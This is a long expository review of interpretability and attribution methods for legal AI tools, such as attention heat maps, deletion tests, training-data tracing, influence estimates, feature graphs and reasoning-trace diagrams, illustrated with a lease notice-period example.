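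A more serious difficulty is that after the first layer, a word's position also holds information about other words. Suppose that in an early layer, the position of "notice" takes 70% of its new content from "30". In a later layer, the position where the model is about to write the answer puts a weight of 0.8 on "notice" and hardly any on "30". A heat map of the later layer would shade "notice", although 56% (0.8 × 0.7) of what the model blended in came originally from "30". Software can multiply weights through the layers in this way, but the result is approximate because the model also transforms the information between layers and carries some of it forward unchanged.

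Current models also draw on the user's instructions, the question and the answer they have written so far. The words of the lease share the remaining weight. A map that rescaled the scores within the lease would look equally vivid whether the lease received 5% or 95% of the total.

### Gradients and deletions

A gradient measures how fast an output would change if the model's input changed slightly. The model represents each word by a list of numbers, so software can work out how sensitive the score for an answer is to each of them. One common method multiplies these sensitivities by the numbers themselves and adds up the results:

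scoreⱼ = Σ_d x_jd × ∂y/∂x_jd

Here x_jd is the d-th number for word j, and y is the model's score for the answer. If a word's numbers are 2 and −1 and the gradients are 0.3 and 0.1, the word's score is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. A negative score means that, by this estimate, the word counted against the answer. Attention weights are never negative, so an attention map can't mark such words.

Grad-CAM is a gradient method from image recognition. It suits convolutional networks, which slide a set of small pattern detectors along their input:

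scoreⱼ = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖⱼ)

Aₖⱼ is how strongly detector k responds at position j, and αₖ is the average gradient of the output with respect to that detector's responses. Taking the maximum with 0 sets negative scores to 0, so words that count against the predicted category stay unshaded.

Deleting clause 14 and asking again is a deletion test, which needs no access to the inside of the model. A finer version measures how much the probability of the original answer changes:

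effect of passage s = P(answer | whole document) − P(answer | document without s)

In the lease example, the model gave "60" a probability of 0.5. If removing clause 14 raises that probability to 0.8, the clause's effect is −0.3. This means the clause made the wrong answer less likely, and the reviewer should look elsewhere for the source of "60". An attention map could still shade clause 14 darkly, which could easily lead the reviewer to think the clause had made "60" more likely.

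Deleting one passage at a time fails when a document repeats information. For example, if a lease states a 30-day period both in clause 14 and on a summary sheet at the front, the model can still correctly answer "30 days" after either passage is deleted.

| Text left in the lease | Probability of "30 days" |
|---|---|
| Clause 14 and summary sheet | 0.9 |
| Clause 14 only | 0.9 |
| Summary sheet only | 0.9 |
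| Neither | 0.2 |

If either of two passages is enough to support the answer, removing only one has no effect, so both would score 0 even though the answer depends on having one of them. Gradients can also miss this dependence, because a model that is already confident may barely respond to a small change in either passage.

ContextCite, which Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released in 2024, deals with this by deleting random groups of passages. After each deletion, the software computes the probability of the original answer without asking the model to write a new one. It then fits a simple equation:

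log-odds of the answer ≈ b + w₁k₁ + w₂k₂ + … + wₙkₙ

Each k is 1 if the passage stayed in and 0 if it was removed, and each w is that passage's score. The fitting procedure favours solutions where most scores are 0, on the assumption that a statement usually depends on few passages. It can therefore score a long document with a few dozen runs, whereas trying every combination of 200 clauses would take 2²⁰⁰ runs.

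A simplified version of the calculation uses plain probabilities from the table above. The average probability is 0.9 with clause 14 and 0.55 without it, so the clause scores 0.35, as does the summary sheet. These scores are better than two zeros, but the equation now predicts an impossible probability of 1.075 when both passages are present. Log-odds prevent impossible probabilities, though an equation that adds up separate effects still can't fully represent "either one is enough".

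Deleting a clause can also distort its score. If clause 2 defines "notice" and the test removes it, the model may change its answer because the lease no longer makes sense, and that change will count towards clause 2's score. Providers of closed models generally don't give users attention weights or gradients, and some don't give probabilities either. Without probabilities, a tool has to run the question repeatedly and count the answers. With 50 runs for each version of the lease, a share near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so small effects are hard to distinguish from chance.

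Even so, deletion comes closest to answering a reviewer's question about whether the model used a clause, because it tests whether the output changes when the clause is removed.

### Early uses on legal text

Researchers put heat maps on legal documents before general-purpose chatbots existed. The models they studied sorted text into categories rather than writing it, which made the maps simpler to compute.

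In *Extreme Multi-Label Legal Text Classification*, Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2019) trained networks to tag 57,000 pieces of European Union legislation with subject labels, such as "citrus fruit" or "health control". One network had a single set of attention weights, so its heat map used one colour. Another computed separate weights for each of 4,271 possible labels, so its heat map could show each predicted label in its own colour. A reader could then see which words the network weighted most for each label.

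Separate colours avoid the averaging in the Thomson Reuters recipe, and they were practical because the documents had about five labels each. A legal memo with forty statements would need too many colours, but an interface could show the weights for one statement at a time when the reviewer clicks it. Chalkidis and colleagues suggested that the maps might give useful evidence for the predictions, but they left it to future work to find out how far the maps explained the predictions.

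Górski, Ramakrishna and Nowosielski (2020), in *Towards Grad-CAM Based Explainability in a Legal Text Processing Pipeline*, compared heat maps produced with different ways of turning words into numbers. Their main test used sentences from 50 American decisions on veterans' claims for post-traumatic stress disorder. A convolutional network labelled each sentence by its role in the decision, such as evidence, reasoning or legal rule. They kept the network's design the same and changed the text representation. Some representations, such as word2vec, give a word the same numbers wherever it occurs, while BERT's numbers depend on the rest of the sentence.

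The maps differed a good deal between the two networks. With BERT, 48% of the words in an average sentence scored at least 15% of the top score, compared with 67% for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The networks were almost equally accurate, at 84% and 85% respectively, so the amount of shading had little to do with how often the label was right.

Górski and colleagues also measured the overlap between two maps by dividing the number of words highlighted in both by the number highlighted in at least one. Maps based on BERT and on a version of word2vec trained on news had an average overlap of 0.49 at the 15% threshold. The average fell to 0.30 when they counted only words with at least half the top score.

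Each map could still be an accurate account of its own network, since each representation produced a differently trained one. But a lawyer who takes the dark words to be the legally important ones would get different answers from tools that performed equally well.

In one correctly labelled evidence sentence, the map was darkest on "medical records", as a lawyer would hope. Górski and colleagues ran a kind of deletion test rather than analysing individual maps in detail. They collected the words that had scored highly during training and removed all others from the test sentences. Accuracy held up, but the list was long enough to leave most sentences readable, so the test was fairly easy to pass. The test removed "unmistakable" from a sentence saying that the evidence did not make something "clear and unmistakable", which is a legal standard in veterans' cases. A word can therefore be legally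 important without affecting how a network sorts sentences by role.

### The dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) sets out two conditions that attention weights should meet to explain an output faithfully: they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the output. The researchers mainly tested recurrent networks, an older design that reads text in order, with a single attention layer on top. The networks classified film reviews, news stories and hospital records, answered questions about short texts, and judged whether one sentence followed from another.

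To check whether attention weights agree with gradients, Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by both measures. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. For film reviews, τ averaged 0.37, so the rankings agreed on roughly 68% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. For messages about hockey or baseball, it was about 0.1. Attention's agreement with the effect of deleting single words was similarly weak. Gradients and deletions agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention.

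A simpler network that processed each word separately reached about 0.65 on film reviews. This fits Jain and Wallace's suspicion that the problem arises when a network mixes information between positions and the map then assigns the weights to the original words. Transformers mix information between positions in every layer.

They also changed the weights directly. In one negative film review, moving the network's high weight from "waste" to "was" left its prediction unchanged. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference in other texts too, and a search frequently found weights that were almost as different from the originals as possible but changed the output by no more than 0.01. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few telling words decided the result and moving the weight off them changed it.

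For example, if mixing has left three positions holding the values 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, any set of positive weights that add up to 1 will produce a blend between 1.9 and 2.1. The heat map could therefore be darkest on any of the three words and the output would hardly change.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the conclusions drawn from changing the weights. The network computes its weights with a component trained together with the rest of the model, and Jain and Wallace had replaced that component's output by hand, separately for each text. A film review in their data has 179 words on average, so there are about 179 weights and only one number to predict, and it is unsurprising that many combinations of weights give the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide *an* explanation even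 if it is not the only one.

They then forced the networks to weight all words equally. Performance on the two news tasks barely fell, so attention contributed almost nothing there and shuffling it could prove little. They also retrained the same network from eight random starting points. On records of hospital patients without diabetes, the weights varied widely from one run to the next, so the large differences that Jain and Wallace had found there were less remarkable than they looked. This is a problem for anyone relying on a heat map, because two copies of a tool trained on the same data could shade the same record differently.

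Their most favourable evidence for attention came from using the weights in a simple model that looks at each word without its neighbours. They also trained an adversary, a complete network that imitates the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of real positives it finds.

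| Weights given to the simple model | Film reviews | Diabetes records |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.888 | 0.699 |
| Taken from the original network | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| Taken from the adversary | 0.700 | 0.503 |

The original weights helped the simple model most, so they contained information about which words were useful. The adversary's weights were much worse on these tasks, although they did as well as the originals on a task about types of anaemia.

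On film reviews, a version of the adversary still matched the original network's performance with substantially different attention, though the difference was smaller than in Jain and Wallace's search. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that this should worry anyone who wants attention to give a single faithful account of a decision. They concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

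A reviewer tracing legal text wants a faithful explanation, and Jain and Wallace have the stronger argument on whether attention provides one. The reply to their paper shows that attention weights aren't arbitrary, but not that the darkest words caused the output. Norkute and colleagues argue that their attention shading represented the model's decisions more closely than highlights based on matching text. Two editors worked faster with the shading, but their speed doesn't show whether it was faithful.

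### Evidence since 2019

Both sides of the dispute tested classifiers, not models that write text. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a case closer to drafting, in which a model is instructed not to use a particular word. When the model had a strong tendency to use the word anyway, it put an average of 1.1% of its attention on the word's mention in the instruction if it then used the word, and 1.2% if it avoided it. The words "Do not" received 0.6% in both cases. A heat map of these averages would look practically the same whether or not the model followed the instruction. This is a concern for contracts, where a "not" can reverse an obligation, though averaging over attention heads could have hidden differences in individual heads.

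Attention patterns probably do differ between correct and incorrect output. The network that Katzy and colleagues trained on these patterns predicted whether a code model's completion was correct with 55% to 70% accuracy, depending on the task. Switching off selected attention heads improved the code model's accuracy by up to 13.6%, but switching off too many made it collapse. Attention therefore affects the output, but it took another neural network to find the useful patterns, and a person looking at an averaged map is much less able to see them.

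*A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) urges extreme care in drawing conclusions from attention, but says it can help diagnose models that focus on the wrong part of their input. Attention might help reveal a problem that Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues describe in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025). Their model predicts which statutes apply to the facts of a case, and they noticed that some case descriptions in the standard test data already named the right section of the Indian Penal Code, so a model could score well by finding the number. The researchers hid all numbers in the text, but a heat map with a dark patch over "498A" might also have alerted a developer to the shortcut.

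Pawar and colleagues also ran a deletion test on attention in legal text. Their model assigns a weight to each sentence, separately for each statute, and presents up to three of the highest-weighted sentences as its explanation. For a case under Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which prohibits discrimination, it picked a sentence alleging that officers had repeatedly referred to the applicant's Roma origin. The researchers removed the chosen sentences to see whether the prediction changed, then gave the model only those sentences to see whether the prediction stayed the same.

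| | Indian criminal cases | European human rights cases |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions tested | 59,087 | 1,657 |
| Prediction changed without the chosen sentences | 43% | 12% |
| Prediction survived on the chosen sentences alone | 71% | 90% |

The chosen sentences were often sufficient to produce the prediction but much less often necessary for it. Pawar and colleagues suggest that the European descriptions are long and repetitive. If so, the problem is the same as with a lease that states the notice period twice. They didn't repeat the test with randomly chosen sentences, so it is hard to know how much of the result is due to the attention weights. If three random sentences also preserved the prediction in, say, 80% of European cases, a figure of 90% for the chosen sentences would be much less impressive.

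The low figure for European cases means that a lawyer contesting one of these predictions could discredit every highlighted sentence and still not change the result. In about seven cases out of eight, the prediction would stay the same even if all those sentences were removed from the description.

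## Can a tool trace legal text to training documents or to features inside the model?

For some models, tools can trace legal text both to training documents and to features inside the model. These tools need access to the training data or the model's internal numbers, and a lawyer using a commercial product usually has neither.

Lawyers may need to trace text to training documents when a model drafts without a template. Suppose a lawyer asks for a residential lease and the model writes, "Tenant shall give sixty days' written notice before vacating the demised premises." A heat map can't show where this clause came from, because the prompt contains no lease. If the model learned it from forms written for another state, the notice period may be unenforceable in the lawyer's state. Tracing the clause to those forms is called contributive attribution. Software can look for the same words in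 the training data or estimate how much each training document affected the output.

### Matching words in the training data

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a search system for the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a research laboratory that publishes its models' training data. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the system searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. The search takes seconds because the software has already sorted every position in the data by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. To look up part of an answer, the system finds where that text would fall in the sorted list. The longest match is at one of the two neighbouring entries.

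The software first finds the longest word-for-word matches in the answer, ignoring any that run across the end of a sentence. It then scores each match by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data:

score of match = p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₙ)

The software keeps the matches with the lowest scores, which tend to be long or unusual. The number of matches is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, so a 458-token answer gets 23. For each match, it retrieves up to ten documents, choosing at random if there are more. It then merges overlapping matches and ranks the documents by the keywords they share with the question and answer.

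With invented word frequencies, "the demised premises" might score 0.05 × 0.0000001 × 0.00002, or one in ten trillion. "Tenant shall give" might score one in ten billion, so the software would rank the first phrase higher. This helps to identify a form, since few texts other than leases mention demised premises. But "sixty days" consists of common words, so the filter could drop it even though the lawyer most wants to trace the number.

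The reader sees highlighted phrases in the answer beside a list of training documents, with stronger colours for more relevant ones. Clicking a phrase narrows the list to documents that contain it. Opening a document shows about 500 tokens of context and often the address of the original web page, which could reveal that the clause appears in a form for another state. On 98 conversations from the laboratory's internal use, GPT-4o rated the first document relevant in 63% of cases and the top five relevant in 55%. Documents counted as relevant if they were on the right topic, and the evaluation did not test legal sources.

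Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the output or as support for it. A standard clause may occur in thousands of leases, and removing the ten on screen from the training data might not change the output. If the lawyer had supplied a template, the model could have copied the words from the prompt, and the search would still find them in the training data. The absence of a match doesn't rule out influence either, because the model could have learned the 60-day period from documents that word it differently.

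Small wording changes can also hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after renaming the variables. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens, but did worse on snippets longer than 15 tokens. There it trailed by about 30 to 45 points on a 100-point score for ranking the true source near the top, because each renamed variable broke the match into short pieces that many documents shared. Changing "Tenant" to "Lessee" throughout a lease would probably have a similar effect.

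Matches may also fall mostly outside the conclusion that a reviewer cares about. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to a model's answers to moral questions and found 86% of the matching tokens in the intermediate reasoning, 12% in the explanation and only about 1% in the decision. The decision was presumably the shortest part, which would explain some of the difference.

### Estimating the influence of a document

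Influence methods ask how the output would change if training had given one document slightly more weight. They avoid retraining by comparing gradients:

influence of document d ≈ ∇L(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

L is the loss, which falls as the model assigns more probability to a text. The gradient ∇L measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the model's internal numbers. H describes how sharply the training loss curves around those numbers' current values, and its inverse adjusts the comparison for this curvature.

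This example uses a model with only two internal numbers and leaves out H. If the gradient for "sixty" is (2, 1) and the gradient for a tenancy guide is (1, 1), the guide scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, so a little more training on it would make "sixty" more likely. A local statute with the gradient (−1, 0) would score −2, so more training on it would make "sixty" less likely. Unlike a word search, this calculation can link the answer to documents that share none of its wording.

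*LLM Attributor* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is an early display for such scores. It covers fine-tuning, the extra training of an existing model on a narrower set of documents. The software saves copies of the model during fine-tuning, computes scores from each copy and takes the median, because the order of the documents can distort a single score. The user selects a phrase in the answer and sees the documents that most raised its probability and those that most lowered it, along with keywords and a histogram of all the scores. Another view compares the model's wording with an alternative the user types in.

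Lee and colleagues illustrate the tool with fictional users. One is a developer who has fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on articles about disasters. Her model sometimes blames the 2023 Hawaii wildfires on directed-energy weapons. The display gives the highest score for that phrase to a social media post spreading the conspiracy theory. She deletes the post, adds reliable articles and trains the model again, and the error disappears. Since she made both changes at once, the result can't show that the post caused the error.

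In the other scenario, a college technologist checks a definition of an initial public offering. He finds a similar definition in an influential training document and decides the answer is credible. A lawyer should be wary of this inference. If the model learned the wrong notice period from a faulty form, the answer would match the form, and the display would only show the source of the mistake.

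The estimates can be poor when many documents say the same thing. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. They measured recall, the share of those documents that a method ranked at the top. When the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for the TRAK method and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC. Adding documents that resembled the question but didn't contain the answer reduced TRAK's recall almost to zero. On a second task, which taught rules for sorting objects, no gradient method exceeded 0.32.

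Much of the trouble came from averaging over whole documents, which buries the few tokens that state the fact. The usual loss also produces almost no gradient for a token that the model already predicts confidently:

gradient of usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of log-odds loss

If the model gives the token a probability of 0.99, only 1% of the log-odds gradient remains. Yu and colleagues switched to log-odds and kept each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. In one test with 50 documents per fact, the two changes together raised a simple method's recall from 0.01 to 1.00. Switching to log-odds also helped on an existing set of real-world facts, so the newer estimates may well be more dependable than the 2024 tool's.

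Leases probably make this difficulty worse, because there are thousands of near-identical clauses that a model has almost memorised. Keyword search did well throughout the experiment, but the invented facts contained distinctive words, whereas a search for "tenant" and "notice" would match almost every lease.

### What a feature is

Knowing which documents influenced a clause would not show what the model computed when writing it. Researchers study that computation by examining the numbers inside the model. A single neuron, one of the model's small computing units, often responds to several unrelated things, so its activity is hard to interpret.

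A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the model's internal list of numbers at each position as a sum of learned patterns, called features:

internal numbers ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed pattern and each f is its strength at that position. Training keeps most of the strengths at zero. One public autoencoder for an 8-billion-parameter model has 65,536 features at each layer and uses 100 of them at a time. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts in which it is strongest. If those texts all concern ending a tenancy, researchers might label the feature "notice periods".

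A feature may not be active in every case its label suggests. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completed with the word "during". They expected a feature for saying "during" to be active every time, but no feature was active in all twelve. Similarly, a feature labelled "notice periods" might be active for some leases and not others, and its inactivity wouldn't mean that the model hadn't used the notice clause.

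### Graphs of features

An attribution graph connects features to show how a prompt led to the next word. Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, first train a more readable substitute for part of the model. It consists of transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict what a part of the model will produce from what goes into it. The nodes of the graph are words in the prompt, active features, possible outputs, and error nodes for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce. An arrow's strength is the activity of the feature it leaves multiplied by the weight of the connection:

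strength of arrow from s to t = activity of s × weight from s to t

Incoming arrows with strengths 3, 2 and −1 would give a feature an input of 4.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". It also showed a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin".

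The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested the graph by changing feature activity in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and led the model to name other state capitals. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, changed the answer to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used a representation of the state. A researcher could run a comparable test on the lease by replacing one state's features with another's and checking whether "sixty" became "thirty".

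The graphs capture only part of the computation. In a smaller test model, the largest substitute model chose the same next word as the original on about 50% of prompts, not counting those where the original was wrong or very confident. Adding error nodes makes the outputs match exactly, but what those nodes compute is unexplained. In one representative graph, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced to words in the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes.

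The original graphs take attention weights as given, so they don't explain why the model drew on one position instead of another. This gap matters particularly for legal text. In one example, the model was asked to choose the year in which World War II ended and picked option B. The graph traced this choice to a feature for the correct option but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Similarly, for a question about clause 14, the graph could show arrows from "30" in the lease to "30" in the answer without explaining why the model chose that number. Later in 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, by Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, added explanations of attention to the graphs.

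The graphs also leave out inactive features by default. Ameisen and colleagues found that features for familiar names suppress the features that make the model decline to answer. If the same mechanism leads a model to invent a case, the important event might be that a "can't answer" feature stayed off, and the graph would not show this to a reviewer.

### Legal factors in three models

In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) looked for features that correspond to concepts lawyers already use. They took 26 factors from CATO, an older computer system for reasoning about trade-secret disputes. Each factor is a typical fact that favours one side. For example, the plaintiff's failure to take security measures favours the defendant.

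Zhang and Ashley used language models to write and label short passages about invented companies, giving 6,992 passages that contained a factor and 901 that contained none. A human check of 220 passages, done with the labels hidden, matched the models' labels on 217. They then ran the passages through three models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal numbers for about half the passages and tested the classifiers on the rest.

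The measure was AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random passage with the factor above one without it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Classifiers that could use all the internal numbers at a layer scored at least 0.998 for every factor in every model. The table shows the average AUC across the 26 factors for classifiers limited to a few features from a middle layer.

| Features available to the classifier | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 2B |
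|---|---|---|---|
| Five chosen at random | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.578 |
| The best one | 0.944 | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| The best five | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.986 |

The comparison with random features shows that not just any handful would have worked. However, a classifier that counted words and word pairs, without a language model, was also nearly perfect. The passages make this easy, since three of the four published examples of missing security measures contain the phrase "shared drive with no access controls". The features may therefore track wording that goes with a factor rather than the legal concept itself, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

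Some features also failed to separate factors that lawyers need to distinguish. In the smallest model, the same feature was the best single predictor of two factors: that someone could have learned the secret by taking the product apart, and that the defendant did so. A reviewer shown only this feature couldn't tell which factor the passage described.

Zhang and Ashley show that information about the facts of a dispute is available in the models, which would be a useful starting point for a display. They don't show that this information affects what the models write, because they did not change any features to see whether the outputs changed. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that finding information inside a model doesn't establish how the model uses it.

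### Switching off neurons

Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) did intervene, in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*. They tested seven open models with 4 to 20 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about Chinese, American and Swiss law, and on mathematics, medicine, everyday physical reasoning and translation. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activity by the gradient of the correct answer's probability, the same way gradient heat maps score words.

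For each task, they averaged the scores over training questions, set the top 0.5% of neurons to zero and measured accuracy on new questions. As a control, they set the same number of randomly chosen neurons to zero. These are some of the results, in percent correct.

| Model and questions | All neurons on | Selected neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese law | 64.5 | 0.0 | 59.9 |
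| Qwen3-8B, Swiss law | 14.2 | 1.4 | 43.6 |
| Gemma-3-12b, Chinese law | 28.5 | 0.4 | 51.6 |
| Gemma-3-12b, Swiss law | 39.8 | 1.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Chinese law | 25.0 | 0.0 | 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Swiss law | 35.0 | 0.0 | 9.8 |

The selected neurons clearly matter, but the control is less reassuring than Onami and colleagues suggest. Turning off random neurons changed accuracy by more than 10 points in 12 of 21 comparisons across the seven models and three legal tests, although they write that accuracy stays almost the same. In 10 of those 12, accuracy rose. Turning off random neurons shouldn't improve a model's knowledge of Chinese law by 20 points. The intact models may have often failed to answer in the format the scoring software expected, and turning off neurons happened to change this.

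Scores of zero are further evidence that these results don't isolate legal reasoning. A model that had lost its legal knowledge but could still choose an option would get some questions right by guessing, so one that gets none right has probably stopped producing usable answers.

The comparison between tasks is more informative. In the two Qwen models, switching off the neurons selected for one task ruined performance on nearly all the others. Onami and colleagues then left on the neurons that ranked highly for all seven tasks. There were 2,055 of these out of 5,570 in Llama and none in one other model. Switching off the remaining neurons then mostly harmed only the task they had been selected for.

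The neurons selected for the three legal tests overlapped comparatively often. In three models, switching off the neurons for one legal test also tended to reduce accuracy on the other two, though only weakly. This could reflect legal processing shared across countries. But in several models the legal neurons also overlapped substantially with those for medicine and physical reasoning. Those tests were multiple-choice too, so some of the shared neurons may only help a model choose an answer letter.

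### What a reviewer could use today

OLMoTrace is the only one of these displays that a lawyer could realistically use without technical help. It runs in a web browser, and the user mostly opens documents and notes where they came from. It works only on answers from the laboratory's own models, so it can't trace a draft from a commercial legal product. A vendor with another model's complete training data could build the same display for that model. The laboratory's installation uses a server with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast storage, which a large vendor could afford but most law firms could not.

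A lawyer who suspects that a model borrowed a clause can get some of the benefit of a tracing tool by searching the web or a database of forms for a distinctive phrase. Finding "vacating the demised premises" in another state's form wouldn't prove that the model trained on that form, but it would be a good reason to check the local statute. The lawyer should check the statute anyway, since a clause with no traceable source can be just as unenforceable.

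Calculating influence scores requires the model's internal numbers, the training documents and someone who can run the software. Liu and colleagues consider the classical method to require too much computation for trillions of tokens. It is more practical for a legal publisher that has fine-tuned a model on its own collection and wants to find the documents behind a recurring error. Newer software, such as *dattri-LLM* (2026), is designed to make these calculations practical for large models. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces units inside a model to training examples, then intervenes on the data to check the connection.

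The public library *circuit-tracer* draws attribution graphs in a browser and lets the user change features, but only if someone has already trained transcoders for the model, which is expensive. Even after the software removes the weaker nodes and arrows, a graph can contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Lindsey and colleagues say that their interface takes time to learn, so a lawyer checking a single lease would do better to read the lease.

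Developers of legal tools are the more plausible users. Zhang and Ashley suggest checking whether a model that leaves confidentiality measures out of a case summary also lacks the internal signal for them. If so, the model may have missed them when processing the document. Otherwise, the developer should look for a fault in how the model writes the summary.

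## Do diagrams of a model's reasoning make it easier to check?

Diagrams make a model's written reasoning easier to follow, but the evidence that they help people check it is mixed. In one experiment, students found more planted mistakes in maths solutions with interactive displays than with plain text. In another, students raised more false alarms with some of the structured formats they liked best. Neither experiment used legal text or legal reviewers.

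### Turning a trace into a diagram

The main reason to draw a reasoning trace as a diagram is its length. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small reasoning model that writes more than 15,000 tokens (perhaps 11,000 words) on average for a maths question. A lawyer won't read that much to check one sentence about a notice period.

The ReTrace system works on traces from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that shows users its whole trace. Software splits the trace at every line break and numbers the pieces. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then sorts consecutive pieces into phases: defining the problem, exploring a first solution, checking and refining it, and giving the final answer. Within each phase it marks smaller groups, such as "pausing to rethink" or "try alternative", and it writes a short summary of every phase and group. The software then puts the original text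 back under the summaries, so a user can click through from a phase to the exact words.

ReTrace can draw a model's reasoning in two ways. One display fills the screen with a block for each phase of the reasoning. The blocks start out the same size, so a phase of two lines looks as important as one of two hundred. The other display is a timeline that gives longer phases more space, so a short but decisive phase can be easy to miss.

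For the lease, suppose the model's trace has three steps.

| Step | Text of the trace | Label a second model might add |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The notice clause is clause 14." | Find the clause |
| 2 | "Tenancies usually need 60 days' notice, so clause 14 must require 60." | Interpret the clause |
| 3 | "The tenant must give 60 days' notice." | State the answer |

Step 2 is wrong because it replaces the 30 days in the lease with what leases usually require. The label "Interpret the clause" describes the step fairly, but a reviewer who reads only the labels would find nothing to correct.

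A timeline needs only the order of the steps. A graph also needs arrows showing which steps depend on which, and a tree needs to show where the model tried an alternative. These links are rarely explicit in the trace, so the second model has to infer them. In the lease example, it might draw an arrow from clause 14 to "60 days" because step 2 mentions both. That arrow would be misleading, because the number came from a generalisation about tenancies. A correct graph would be quite useful here, because it would show "60 days" with no arrow from any words in the lease.

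Felder and colleagues showed four experts three early designs, including a diagram with arrows. One expert valued the arrows for guidance, while the others preferred the blocks and the timeline. In long traces the arrows crossed and users had to search for the next box, so the researchers dropped the arrow diagram before their main study.

Felder and colleagues acknowledge that the second model can make mistakes at every stage. In one of their published examples, about a girl saving for a wallet, DeepSeek-R1 reaches the answer of $5, then repeats the calculation and gets $5 again. Gemini labels the repeat "Correction". Someone who saw only the label would think that DeepSeek-R1 had found and fixed an error. ReTrace lets users open the original text, which is a good safeguard, but users who open every box lose much of the diagram's benefit.

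A second model may also accept a flawed step if the final answer is right. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* tested reasoning models on solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning. Some leading models scored as low as 48% at grading these solutions, although they could solve the problems almost perfectly. They often worked out the answer, got the same one as the solution, and didn't check each step carefully. People were only 6% worse at grading such solutions than at solving the problems.

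If the lease had required 60 days, the same three-step trace would have reached the right answer by luck. A second model could easily approve step 2, and the reviewer would get no warning that the first model hadn't relied on the lease. The problem would show up with the next lease that had a 30-day clause.

Missing steps are even harder to show in a diagram. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a trace can be coherent from one step to the next and still skip reasoning that only a strong model could fill in. If the trace went straight from "clause 14" to "60 days", an arrow between the two boxes would make the jump look like a step someone had checked.

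### Understanding a trace and judging its answer

A reviewer can understand exactly how a trace reaches its conclusion without noticing that the conclusion is wrong. Felder and colleagues measured both abilities in 18 participants, 11 of them from computer science or engineering. Each participant studied three traces, one as plain text, one as blocks and one as a timeline. The traces were for a reading question about a medieval war, an arithmetic problem about clip sales, and a logic puzzle about who lives in which house.

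| | Plain text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of participant's summary of the trace (median, 0 to 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Found where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Ease of the task (median, 1 to 7) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Perceived workload (median, lower is better) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| Judged the answer correctly | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

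Participants described the model's strategy better with either diagram and found the work easier. The improvement in ease was statistically significant for the timeline, and the reduction in workload was significant for the blocks. All but one participant preferred a diagram to the plain trace, which one participant compared to a book without chapters.

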